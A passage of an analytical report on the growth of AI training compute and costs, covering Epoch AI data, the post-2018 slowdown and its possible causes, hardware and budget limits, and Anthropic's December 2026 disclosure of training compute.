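Costs grew 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.6-fold annual growth in chip-hours since 2018. The two figures cover different periods, but their similarity suggests that an hour on a frontier chip cost about the same from one generation to the next, while newer chips did more work in that hour.

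Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives faster cost growth, 3.5 times a year, but no method or period. The figure probably refers to frontier language models since 2020, whose training compute has grown fivefold a year. If so, price-performance grew 1.43 times a year (5 divided by 3.5), in line with the estimate from chip sales. The 2024 study starts in late 2015 and includes game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which flatten the trend because they were expensive for their time.

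AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have the same effect on the large-scale models in Epoch AI's 2023 analysis. The cost of those models grew much more slowly than the cost of notable models as a whole.

| Cost estimate | Models and period | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2023 analysis | 124, 2009 to 2022 | 3.2 times | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Large-scale models, 2023 analysis | 25, 2015 to 2022 | 1.6 times | 1.3 to 2.5 |
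| Frontier models, amortized cost | 41, 2015 to 2023 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Frontier models, amortized cost without TPUs | 22, 2015 to 2023 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Frontier models, cloud prices | 36, 2015 to 2023 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Epoch AI's dashboard, November 2026 | not stated | 3.5 times | not stated |

The cost of the most expensive known runs has grown more slowly than the dashboard figure. On his site *Old/New*, Dror Poleg tracks the highest training cost in Epoch AI's data and finds a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026. The cost about doubled each year, reaching around $400 million if GPT-4 cost $40 million. Compute estimates suggest a similar rise. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, and with price-performance improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, it would have cost about nine times as much. Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some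 models, however, so a more expensive run may be missing.

### What the 2018 trend would have cost

The identity also shows why OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which compute grew by a factor of 11.5 a year, could not have lasted into the mid-2020s. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending has to grow by a factor of 7.7 a year to sustain that trend. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train at 2020 cloud prices, and after six years of that spending growth, a training run would cost more than $1 trillion.

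| Growth in training compute | Growth in spending | Cost in 2026 of a run that cost $5 million in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 times a year | 7.7 times a year | $1 trillion |
| 5.3 times a year | 3.5 times a year | $9 billion |
| 4.2 times a year | 2.8 times a year | $2.4 billion |
| 3.6 times a year | 2.4 times a year | $1 billion |
| 3.0 times a year | 2.0 times a year | $320 million |

Even the $9 billion in the second row is far above the highest known cost. Part of the gap arises because the starting figure uses cloud prices, which are about twice as high as amortized costs. But half of $9 billion is still more than ten times the $400 million implied by Poleg's chart. On the same basis, the cost of the largest known run has grown about 2.3 times a year since GPT-3, closer to the 2024 study's rate than to the dashboard's. Either the dashboard figure describes a typical top-five language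 model better than the most expensive one, or the most expensive recent runs are missing from the data.

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser made a similar extrapolation and compared the result with the size of the US economy. They priced compute at about $450 per petaflop/s-day, assuming that Google's rented chips ran at full speed, which kept their estimates low. GPT-3 needed about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, but their trend line was at 20,000 on the day of its release, which would have cost $9.4 million. By the end of 2021, the line had passed a million petaflop/s-days and $450 million. In October 2022, it would have reached $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory.

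At constant prices, the cost of a run on the 2018 trend line would have exceeded US GDP in June 2026. Cheaper computing would delay that date only to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The delay is short because each doubling of price-performance offsets only one doubling of compute, and compute on the trend line doubles every 3.4 months.

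Their result for 2026 is more than 20 times the $1 trillion in the table above because they start from the trend line, where the cost is almost twice as high, and hold prices constant in the basic case. The exact position of the line matters little, since using the earlier refit of OpenAI's 15 systems instead would bring the GDP date forward by only seven months.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. Their calculation is strong evidence that such growth couldn't continue, but it doesn't show that cost ended it, since GPT-3 fell well below the trend line even though it cost only a few million dollars to train.

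### Checking the estimates against hardware

Records of chips, computer clusters and company spending draw on different evidence from the training-compute estimates, so they don't share the same errors, although Epoch AI compiled most of these records. Several series measure computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
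|---|---|---|
| Computing power of leading AI supercomputers | since 2019 | 2.5 times |
| Total computing power of Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3 times |
| Total computing power of all AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| OpenAI's compute spending | recent years | 3 times |
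| Anthropic's compute spending | since 2023 | 4 times |

The supercomputer series most closely matches the machines used in training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is equivalent to Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 times a year. In the breakdown of frontier models, the number of chips and their speed together grew at almost the same rate, 2.4 times a year. Training time grew 1.4 to 1.5 times a year, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives 3.5 to 3.8. A small rise in utilization brings the total to about four times a year, close to the 4.2 estimated directly from the models.

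The hardware evidence therefore supports growth of roughly four times a year since the late 2010s. It also makes a return to 11.5 times a year very unlikely, since runs would have had to get several times longer every year.

Data centers have grown faster in the past two years. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since reached about 1.5 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Combined with training times that lengthen 1.4-fold a year, this would allow the compute used in a run to grow about 4.6-fold a year. That is an upper estimate for runs at one site, because owners divide their data centers among many jobs. The record for power capacity has doubled more slowly, every ten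 months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt.

By contrast, growth in chip sales has slowed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the surge in demand after ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

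Company spending has risen fastest. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending grows 3 to 4 times a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year, total compute grows 4.5 to 6 times a year. That range includes the fivefold annual growth in training compute for top language models.

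The match is less close than it appears, because these budgets also pay for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute costs for 2025 at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. Even the training figure covers many runs. A developer's total spending can therefore triple or quadruple each year while the cost of the largest known run only doubles, as appears to have happened since GPT-4.

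### How one run can outgrow the stock of chips

Training compute for top language models has grown fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Compute per run can grow faster than the stock if runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips. Longer runs have accounted for much of the difference so far. Dividing the fivefold growth by the 1.4-fold annual growth in training time leaves 3.6-fold growth a year, only slightly more than the growth of the stock. Hardware in frontier runs also grew about as fast as the stock in earlier years. It grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2018, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total stock has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

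Once runs stop getting longer, any excess growth has to come from using a larger share of the available chips. That share is still small. GPT-6 Astra's reported total of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP is about what 90,000 H100s could do in a year at 35 percent utilization. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025, so the run used about 0.6 percent of what those chips could do in a year at the same utilization.

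If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.5- to 3.3-fold, the run's share of the world's annual capacity will grow 1.5- to 2-fold each year and reach 10 percent in four to seven years. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the operational supply at the end of 2025, so a run using 10 percent of annual capacity would occupy all the computing power of a company with OpenAI's present share for nearly a full year.

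Companies can also increase their share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational supply. In Epoch AI's example, the two companies start with a combined 20 percent, and their capacity grows fourfold a year while the world total triples annually. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current pace of chip sales, they would reach 80 percent in about three years.

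After that, the companies could grow little faster than chip production. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, based on the data centers Anthropic has already arranged to use.

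## Why growth at the frontier slowed

Nobody has established why growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch AI, whose fits provide much of the evidence for the slowdown, says it doesn't have enough information to identify the cause. The cause is hard to identify partly because the proposed explanations address two different events, and an explanation of one may not account for the other. Growth in training compute among the ten largest models fell from about seven times a year to about four, most likely between late 2016 and mid-2019. Separately, the compute record for a single training run barely rose from October 2017 to August 2021.

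### Unused capacity

Epoch AI suggests, though it isn't confident, that AI developers had a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, because early deep learning experiments were small for the hardware that already existed. Once researchers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could expand quickly by filling small but fast-growing clusters of graphics chips. In this account, growth slowed beyond about 10²² FLOP because a run then needed a large dedicated cluster and better chips.

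The chip-time formula shows why 10²² FLOP might have been a barrier. According to OpenAI, large-scale results between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 graphics chips, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s. At one-third utilization, a run of 10²² FLOP would have needed about 1,200 of the faster chips for a month. At the speed OpenAI later reported for the chips that trained GPT-3, about 160 chips could have finished the run in the same time.

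Three of the largest runs of the period, GNMT in 2016, ResNeXt in 2018 and RoBERTa Large in 2019, fell just short of this level, at between 6.6 and 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Across these runs, compute grew by about a third in almost three years, as the account predicts, but three examples are weak evidence.

Two facts count against the idea that hardware capacity limited training runs to about 10²² FLOP. First, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more than that in 2017, according to estimates in Epoch AI's table of compute-intensive models, so at least one company already had the hardware. Second, the tenth-largest model of any kind at the end of 2018 had used only 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the tenth-largest didn't pass 10²² until about 2020. Many frontier models were therefore still well below the supposed barrier when growth slowed. If capacity ran out, it probably ran out at different levels for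 different developers.

### Were the fast years the exception?

If developers were using up spare capacity before 2018, the fast growth of those years needs more explanation than the slower growth that followed. According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning before 2012. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight chips rated at 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s each, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days.

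The table uses the geometric midpoint of each range and an assumed gap of two years between the two periods. It compares the result with Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models since 2018. The remainder is the part that the number and speed of the chips don't account for.

| Factor | Growth per year, 2012–2014 to 2014–2016 | Growth per year since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 3.3 times | 1.69 times |
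| Speed per chip | 2.2 times | 1.41 times |
| Remainder, mainly longer runs | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
| Training compute | 10 times | 4.17 times |

OpenAI's ranges are wide, so the early figures are approximate, but the number of chips and their speed both grew much faster in the early period. A laboratory that has barely used its equipment can easily make a one-time jump from three chips to thirty.

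Slower improvement in chips matters more than most accounts suggest. If speed per chip had kept growing 2.2 times a year after 2018 and nothing else had changed, training compute would have grown 6.6 times a year, close to the 6.9 times a year that Epoch AI measured for frontier models up to June 2020. The slower improvement could therefore account for most of the slowdown, provided the early figure is about right.

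Growth since 2018 has still been fast by historical standards. Before 2010, training compute grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, roughly in line with hardware. The present rate is far higher because companies keep spending more, so their budgets are an obvious possible limit on growth.

### Budgets and the cost of the record runs

Critics of the 2018 trend raised the budget problem almost immediately. *On AI and Compute* reports Ryan Carey's observation that compute per dollar was growing around 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest projects. Companies were investing more to make up the difference.

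Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018) argues that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. Anyone who considered compute a main driver of progress should therefore expect a slowdown fairly soon, and expect AI to be less advanced at that point than they had hoped. Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation because people usually see rising research costs in other fields as a bad sign. In drug development, for example, spending has grown exponentially while progress has stayed steady.

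Garfinkel cited Carey's view that the trend would reach physical and financial limits within the decade. Growth at the frontier slowed sooner, perhaps before he wrote. His argument shows why such a trend must eventually end, but it doesn't establish how much companies would spend before stopping.

Sevilla and colleagues list budget caps as one possible cause of slow growth in large-scale models between 2016 and 2022. They cite an estimate that Google's T5 language model project cost $10 million in cloud computing, and note that OpenAI had received $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. We can test the budget explanation using their rough costs for three large runs. The last column divides each cost by Epoch AI's compute estimate.

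| Run | Date | Estimated cost | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | $35 million | $103 |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | $12 million | $109 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $4.6 million | $15 |

The largest run of 2020 cost about an eighth as much as the largest run of 2017, so a fixed cost ceiling can't explain the slowdown. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, $35 million would have bought 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020, almost as much as PaLM used two years later.

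The cost estimates come from different sources and aren't fully comparable. They imply that the price of computation fell by a factor of seven in the seven months between AlphaStar and GPT-3, which is implausible. If we instead take the price of computation for GPT-3 and adjust it for the usual improvement in price-performance, AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $10 million in 2017, and GPT-3 would still have cost only half as much.

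OpenAI's budget may have been tighter than Google's, but Microsoft's credits would have paid for more than 100 runs like GPT-3. With only a tenth of those credits, OpenAI could have done a single run ten times larger.

A limit on how quickly companies raise their budgets fits the evidence better than a fixed ceiling on spending. Spending on frontier runs kept growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, but the 2018 trend would have required nearly eightfold growth. A limit on budget growth is also consistent with the unused capacity, because a few more chips need no special approval, while a run that costs millions does.

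### Spreading one run across many chips

Engineering problems could have slowed growth even where companies had enough money. In data parallelism, the simplest way to use many chips, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the system combines the resulting updates. Adding chips means using more examples for each update, and beyond a certain point the extra examples barely help. OpenAI gives this as the reason larger runs had limited value between 2014 and 2016.

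Developers got around the problem in the next two years by learning to train on very large batches of examples and by adopting methods that spread easily across many chips. These methods included architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, and expert iteration, in which a system such as AlphaGo Zero learns from the results of its own search. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped. Some of the fast growth of 2016 and 2017 therefore came from removing an earlier obstacle.

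A different problem appears when a model no longer fits in the memory of one chip. According to Sevilla and colleagues, developers then have to divide its layers among several chips and train them in parallel, which often takes a dedicated engineering team. Lohn notes that models with many more than a billion parameters often don't fit on one chip. OpenAI's GPT-2 passed a billion parameters in February 2019. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

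These dates fit the record plateau better than the start of the frontier slowdown, which most likely came about a year before GPT-2. The effect is also limited. The chips that trained GPT-3 ran at about a fifth of their peak speed, so even perfect utilization would have allowed only about five times as much compute in the same time, whereas the record fell more than 500-fold short of OpenAI's trend.

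Mistakes are another reason for caution, since developers often can't correct them after training. Because of a bug, OpenAI removed only some of the overlap between GPT-3's training data and its evaluation tests. It decided that retraining the model would cost too much. That seems inconsistent with its $500 million in credits, since a second run would have used less than 1 percent of them. A developer that expects only one attempt has good reason to increase the size of its runs in smaller steps.

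### The chip shortage and unpublished models

The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 came too late to cause a slowdown around 2018. Sevilla and colleagues proposed it as an explanation for slow growth from 2016 to 2022, and it could have affected the end of that period. They cite a survey in which graphics chips sold for up to three times the recommended price in Germany and Austria in 2021. They also mention reports that Nvidia couldn't supply enough A100 chips and that cloud customers had to wait for computing time.

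The shortage seems to have had little effect on frontier models. The training compute of the tenth-largest model still grew nearly fourfold a year between May 2020 and the end of 2021. But the shortage may have delayed individual runs and helped prolong the plateau in record training compute.

Sevilla and colleagues also suggest that companies may have trained large models without publishing them. A constant level of secrecy wouldn't change the growth rate, so companies would have had to start hiding more of their largest models around 2018. After five years, training compute that grows 6.9 times a year is 12 times higher than compute that grows 4.2 times a year. To account for the frontier slowdown, most of the ten largest models would have to be missing from the data.

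An unpublished run large enough to match OpenAI's 2018 trend is even less plausible, since by May 2020 it would have cost about $2.5 billion at GPT-3's price per unit of compute. Unpublished models could explain one or two missing record-size runs, but probably not the whole slowdown.

### Diminishing returns

Lohn argued in 2023 that the largest models were growing more slowly because each increase in spending bought a smaller improvement. His main example is a curve, published by OpenAI, that relates training compute to the share of programming problems its models solved. He converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million. A $10 million model would then solve about 64 percent of the problems, a $100 million model 74 percent, a $1 billion model about 80 percent and a $1 trillion model 91 percent.

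Cheaper methods could do better than scaling alone. Developers who adapted GPT-4 to programming had already reached 94.4 percent. Lohn calculated that reaching that level only by scaling would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Larger models also cost more to run. He estimated that spending 100 times more on training makes a model about ten times as expensive to run. Users often chose smaller models. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA had 25 times as many downloads as a version nine times its size.

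The curve is less discouraging when it shows failures instead of successes, because each tenfold increase in spending cuts the failure rate by about a quarter, from 36 percent to 26 percent and then to 20 percent. Returns diminish smoothly along the whole curve, so it does not explain a sudden change in 2018. The curve also describes models from the GPT-4 period, years after the break. Scaling continued to improve models in the meantime, and Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to it.

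Lohn expected companies to become more reluctant to train ever-larger models, but the compute used in the largest known run kept growing. Gemini Ultra appeared in December 2023, the same month as his brief, and Grok 4 used ten times as much compute 19 months later. That is a growth rate of 4.3 times a year, about the same as the earlier trend. The gap between GPT models, which had roughly doubled each time, also stopped doubling. Another doubling, to 2,000 days, would have put GPT-5 in September 2028, but OpenAI released it in the summer of 2025.

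He was right that nobody was likely to return to the growth rate of the 2010s. OpenAI's 2018 trend would have required a 48-fold increase over those 19 months. OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which supports part of his argument. Transformer attributes the drop to a shortage of chips and to new ways of training models to reason, which for a time produced similar gains at a small fraction of the cost. Training compute then rose again with GPT-6 Astra. Diminishing returns seem to affect when developers scale up, but they haven't stopped them from doing so.

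### From game-playing programs to language models

A simpler explanation for the record plateau is the kind of system that held the record, AlphaGo Zero. It generated its own training data by playing against itself, so DeepMind could use more compute without collecting more data. The games could also run on many chips at once. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the publicity might have justified the cost. But the program already played far better than any human, so a version ten times larger would have added little.

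Language models were the next systems to reach that scale, but they started far behind. In 2017, the original Transformer used about 44,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero. Language models as a group didn't catch up with the frontier until around 2020. The plateau in record training compute thus coincides with the period after the line of work that included AlphaGo Zero ended and before language models matured.

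OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3, so a large training run could pay for itself, which wasn't possible with a Go program. But a product has to run for millions of users, and the chips that serve them aren't available for training.

This explanation works less well for the frontier slowdown, which remains when Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. There is also evidence of a slowdown within computer vision. The compute of the largest vision models doubled every 4.8 months from AlexNet in 2012 to ResNeXt in May 2018, and every 13 months after that. A change in the mix of fields can't by itself cause a slowdown within one field, although developers may have neglected vision as they turned to language.

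### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The published data are mostly compute estimates and release dates, which fit several explanations for the slowdown. The companies' own records would make it easier to tell which explanations are right.

| Explanation | What should have happened | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused capacity | The largest run took up a growing share of a company's chips until about 2018 | Chip inventories and job logs from 2012 to 2018 |
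| Budgets | Managers rejected or reduced planned runs because of cost | Budget requests and approvals |
| Engineering | Larger runs failed more often or used chips less efficiently | Logs of failed and abandoned runs |
| Chip shortage | Companies postponed runs after 2020 | Order and delivery dates |
| Unpublished models | Companies used far more compute than their known projects required | Chip purchases compared with known runs |
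| Diminishing returns | Developers predicted small gains and chose smaller models | Internal performance forecasts |
| Change in type of model | Growth stayed steady within each field | Separate trends for each field |

The frontier slowdown probably had more than one cause. Most plausibly, developers had used up their easiest opportunities to add chips just as chip speeds began to improve more slowly. The shift from games to language models better explains the stall in the record. Both conclusions are tentative because the early hardware figures are rough and the date of the frontier break is uncertain by almost three years.

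### Which constraints still operate

Some limits that barely mattered in 2018 have since become important. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long a developer has to wait for computing power at different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | Main requirement | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
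| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times are unlikely to have caused the earlier slowdown, because AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 fall at or near the top of the table, where lead times are short. Epoch AI estimates that at today's scale, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It calculates that the trend in OpenAI's computing resources would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

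The five-year delay depends on how investors behave. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, which would add less than two years if developers planned them in advance. Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in stages and check the returns before committing more money, so the delays add up.

OpenAI has grown faster than that forecast assumed. Epoch AI based its growth rate of 2.2 times a year on the company's spending, but OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. The company then planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Lead times can also be shorter than usual. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

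Developers can avoid some of the wait by taking over chips that already exist. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than 40 percent of the world's operational supply. Developers can draw on the rest, as they did on unused capacity in the early 2010s, but they can use it up only once.

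Competition for chips within each company is a more immediate limit. In 2025, Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible." By the end of the year, such a run would have needed only about a fifth of OpenAI's chips. But OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and that need is growing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

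Money is a looser constraint for now. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion in debt for data centers and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Google and the chip company Broadcom guaranteed part of the payments. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. But the large cloud companies have less room to increase spending than before. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

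Several forecasters expect budgets to become the main limit again toward the end of the decade. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converts OpenAI's spending projections into compute and finds that growth continues near its past rate until about 2028, then slows. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown by a factor of 3.55 a year. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and Nesov doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

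If spending on each system stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which Nesov puts at 1.4 times a year. A commenter on his post expects about 1.56 times, because chip factories would keep expanding and chip makers would have to accept lower profit margins. Even at the higher rate, the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov projects from 2022 to 2028 would take another 17 years to repeat.

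## What developers disclose and what outsiders estimate

The older part of the compute trend is based on figures that developers published, such as OpenAI's for GPT-3 and Google's for LaMDA. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic have been similarly secretive about their leading models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few large exceptions. Most of the recent points near the top of the trend are therefore outsiders' estimates. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that people usually overestimate the compute behind its models.

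### Estimating a run from outside

Epoch AI estimates training compute from whatever evidence it can find. If the developer or a news report reveals the number of chips and the length of the run, the chip-time formula gives a total, but guessing even one missing input can change the result several times over. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president said only that the run used more than 100,000 graphics chips. At 35 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would perform 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, so the same number would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 10²⁷ in 150 days. The last figure is consistent with the total that the New York Times reported, but the chip count alone is equally consistent with a run a quarter of that size.

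If nothing is known about the hardware, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It uses models whose compute is known to work out how scores rise with compute, then finds the amount that would normally produce the new model's score. This assumes that the developer is about as efficient as the developers of those other models. If it needs only a fifth of the usual compute to reach a given score, the estimate will be five times too high.

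Outsiders can also use prices to estimate a model's size. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times more to use than earlier models and suggests that it may be about five times larger. Even if that is right, its training compute could be 5 times higher if Anthropic used the same amount of data, or 25 times higher if it increased the data in proportion to the model's size. Outsiders also have to guess how much of the price is profit.

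Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade, "speculative", allows for a factor of 31 in either direction, so a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An estimate that is five times too high is well within that range. Errors in recent estimates may also all be in the same direction, which is a more serious problem for the trend because adding more models wouldn't cancel them out.

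### Anthropic's statement of December 4

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a performance measure for Anthropic's models that companies rarely share. He was responding to an OpenAI proposal about how to slow AI development when necessary. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

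Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, posted the same information that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some of the models used considerably less. McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN. Post-training is all training after the initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining), including reinforcement learning. If the figure had covered only pretraining, the models' total compute could have been far above 10²⁶ FLOP.

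The statement covers most of the year's models, and Anthropic's releases include several small ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the fullest account of Kaplan's article, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. It describes the last as clearly stronger than anything Anthropic was selling. The training compute of all three is unknown.

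Readers also can't tell from a ceiling how wrong the public estimates were. Nesov's revision is a useful example because he spelled out his assumptions. He had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly by working out how large a model could be and still earn a plausible profit at Anthropic's prices. After the disclosure, he thought a smaller model was more likely. The token and compute figures below follow from his other numbers and the rule of six.

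| Nesov's assumptions for Opus 4 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Hardware, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The estimate fell by a factor of four, although the prices he started from had not changed. To reconcile those prices with a smaller model, he now assumes that the chips serving users run at about 40 percent efficiency instead of 60 to 70 percent. His revised hardware assumptions also lower the estimate by a factor of four. Halving the number of chips accounts for a factor of two, and the change in number format accounts for another, because an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

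Anthropic had some reason to publicize a low figure, because a company might like to be seen below 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use for their rules on frontier models. Two facts make deliberate understatement less likely. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP, which McCandlish expects would affect his company more than most others. He also acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside.

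McCandlish noted that Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data, and he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If he is right, Anthropic's models are a poor guide to how much outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute. Epoch AI's dashboard was last updated in November, so its growth rate of five times a year predates the disclosure.

### The trend projected to December 2026

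If the largest training run grew four to five times a year from GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, it would reach roughly 2.6 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP six and a half years later, in December 2026.

| Run or projection | Training compute | Multiple of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | less than 10²⁶ FLOP | less than 1 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, as reported | nearly 10²⁷ FLOP | nearly 10 |
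| Growth of 4 times a year from GPT-3 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 26 |
| Growth of 5 times a year from GPT-3 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 110 |

The projection for the world's largest training run is 26 to 110 times Anthropic's ceiling for its own ordinary releases. GPT-6 Astra used about ten times as much compute as those releases. Only the remaining factor of 3 to 11, between GPT-6 Astra and the projection, counts against the trend, and the evidence for it comes from OpenAI and the New York Times, not from Anthropic's statement.

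The disclosure could still lower the measured growth rate if Epoch AI's sample includes Claude models with inflated estimates. Suppose all the estimates were accurate in 2020, but those for Anthropic's models became steadily more inflated until they were five times too high by 2026. If Anthropic's models made up a quarter of the sample, true growth would be about 4.7 times a year instead of 5. If every developer's estimates had the same error, true growth would be 3.8 times a year. The effect on a top-five trend may be smaller still, since a model would drop out of the top five once its inflated estimate was corrected, and another large model would take its place.

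The disclosure weakens the assumption that the most capable models come from the largest training runs. Some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model still below 10²⁶ in November 2026 used less than five times as much, which is growth of at most 1.5 times a year since GPT-4. Lohn's definition of the frontier requires at least a tenth of the record holder's compute, so it would have excluded many of these models once GPT-6 Astra held the record.

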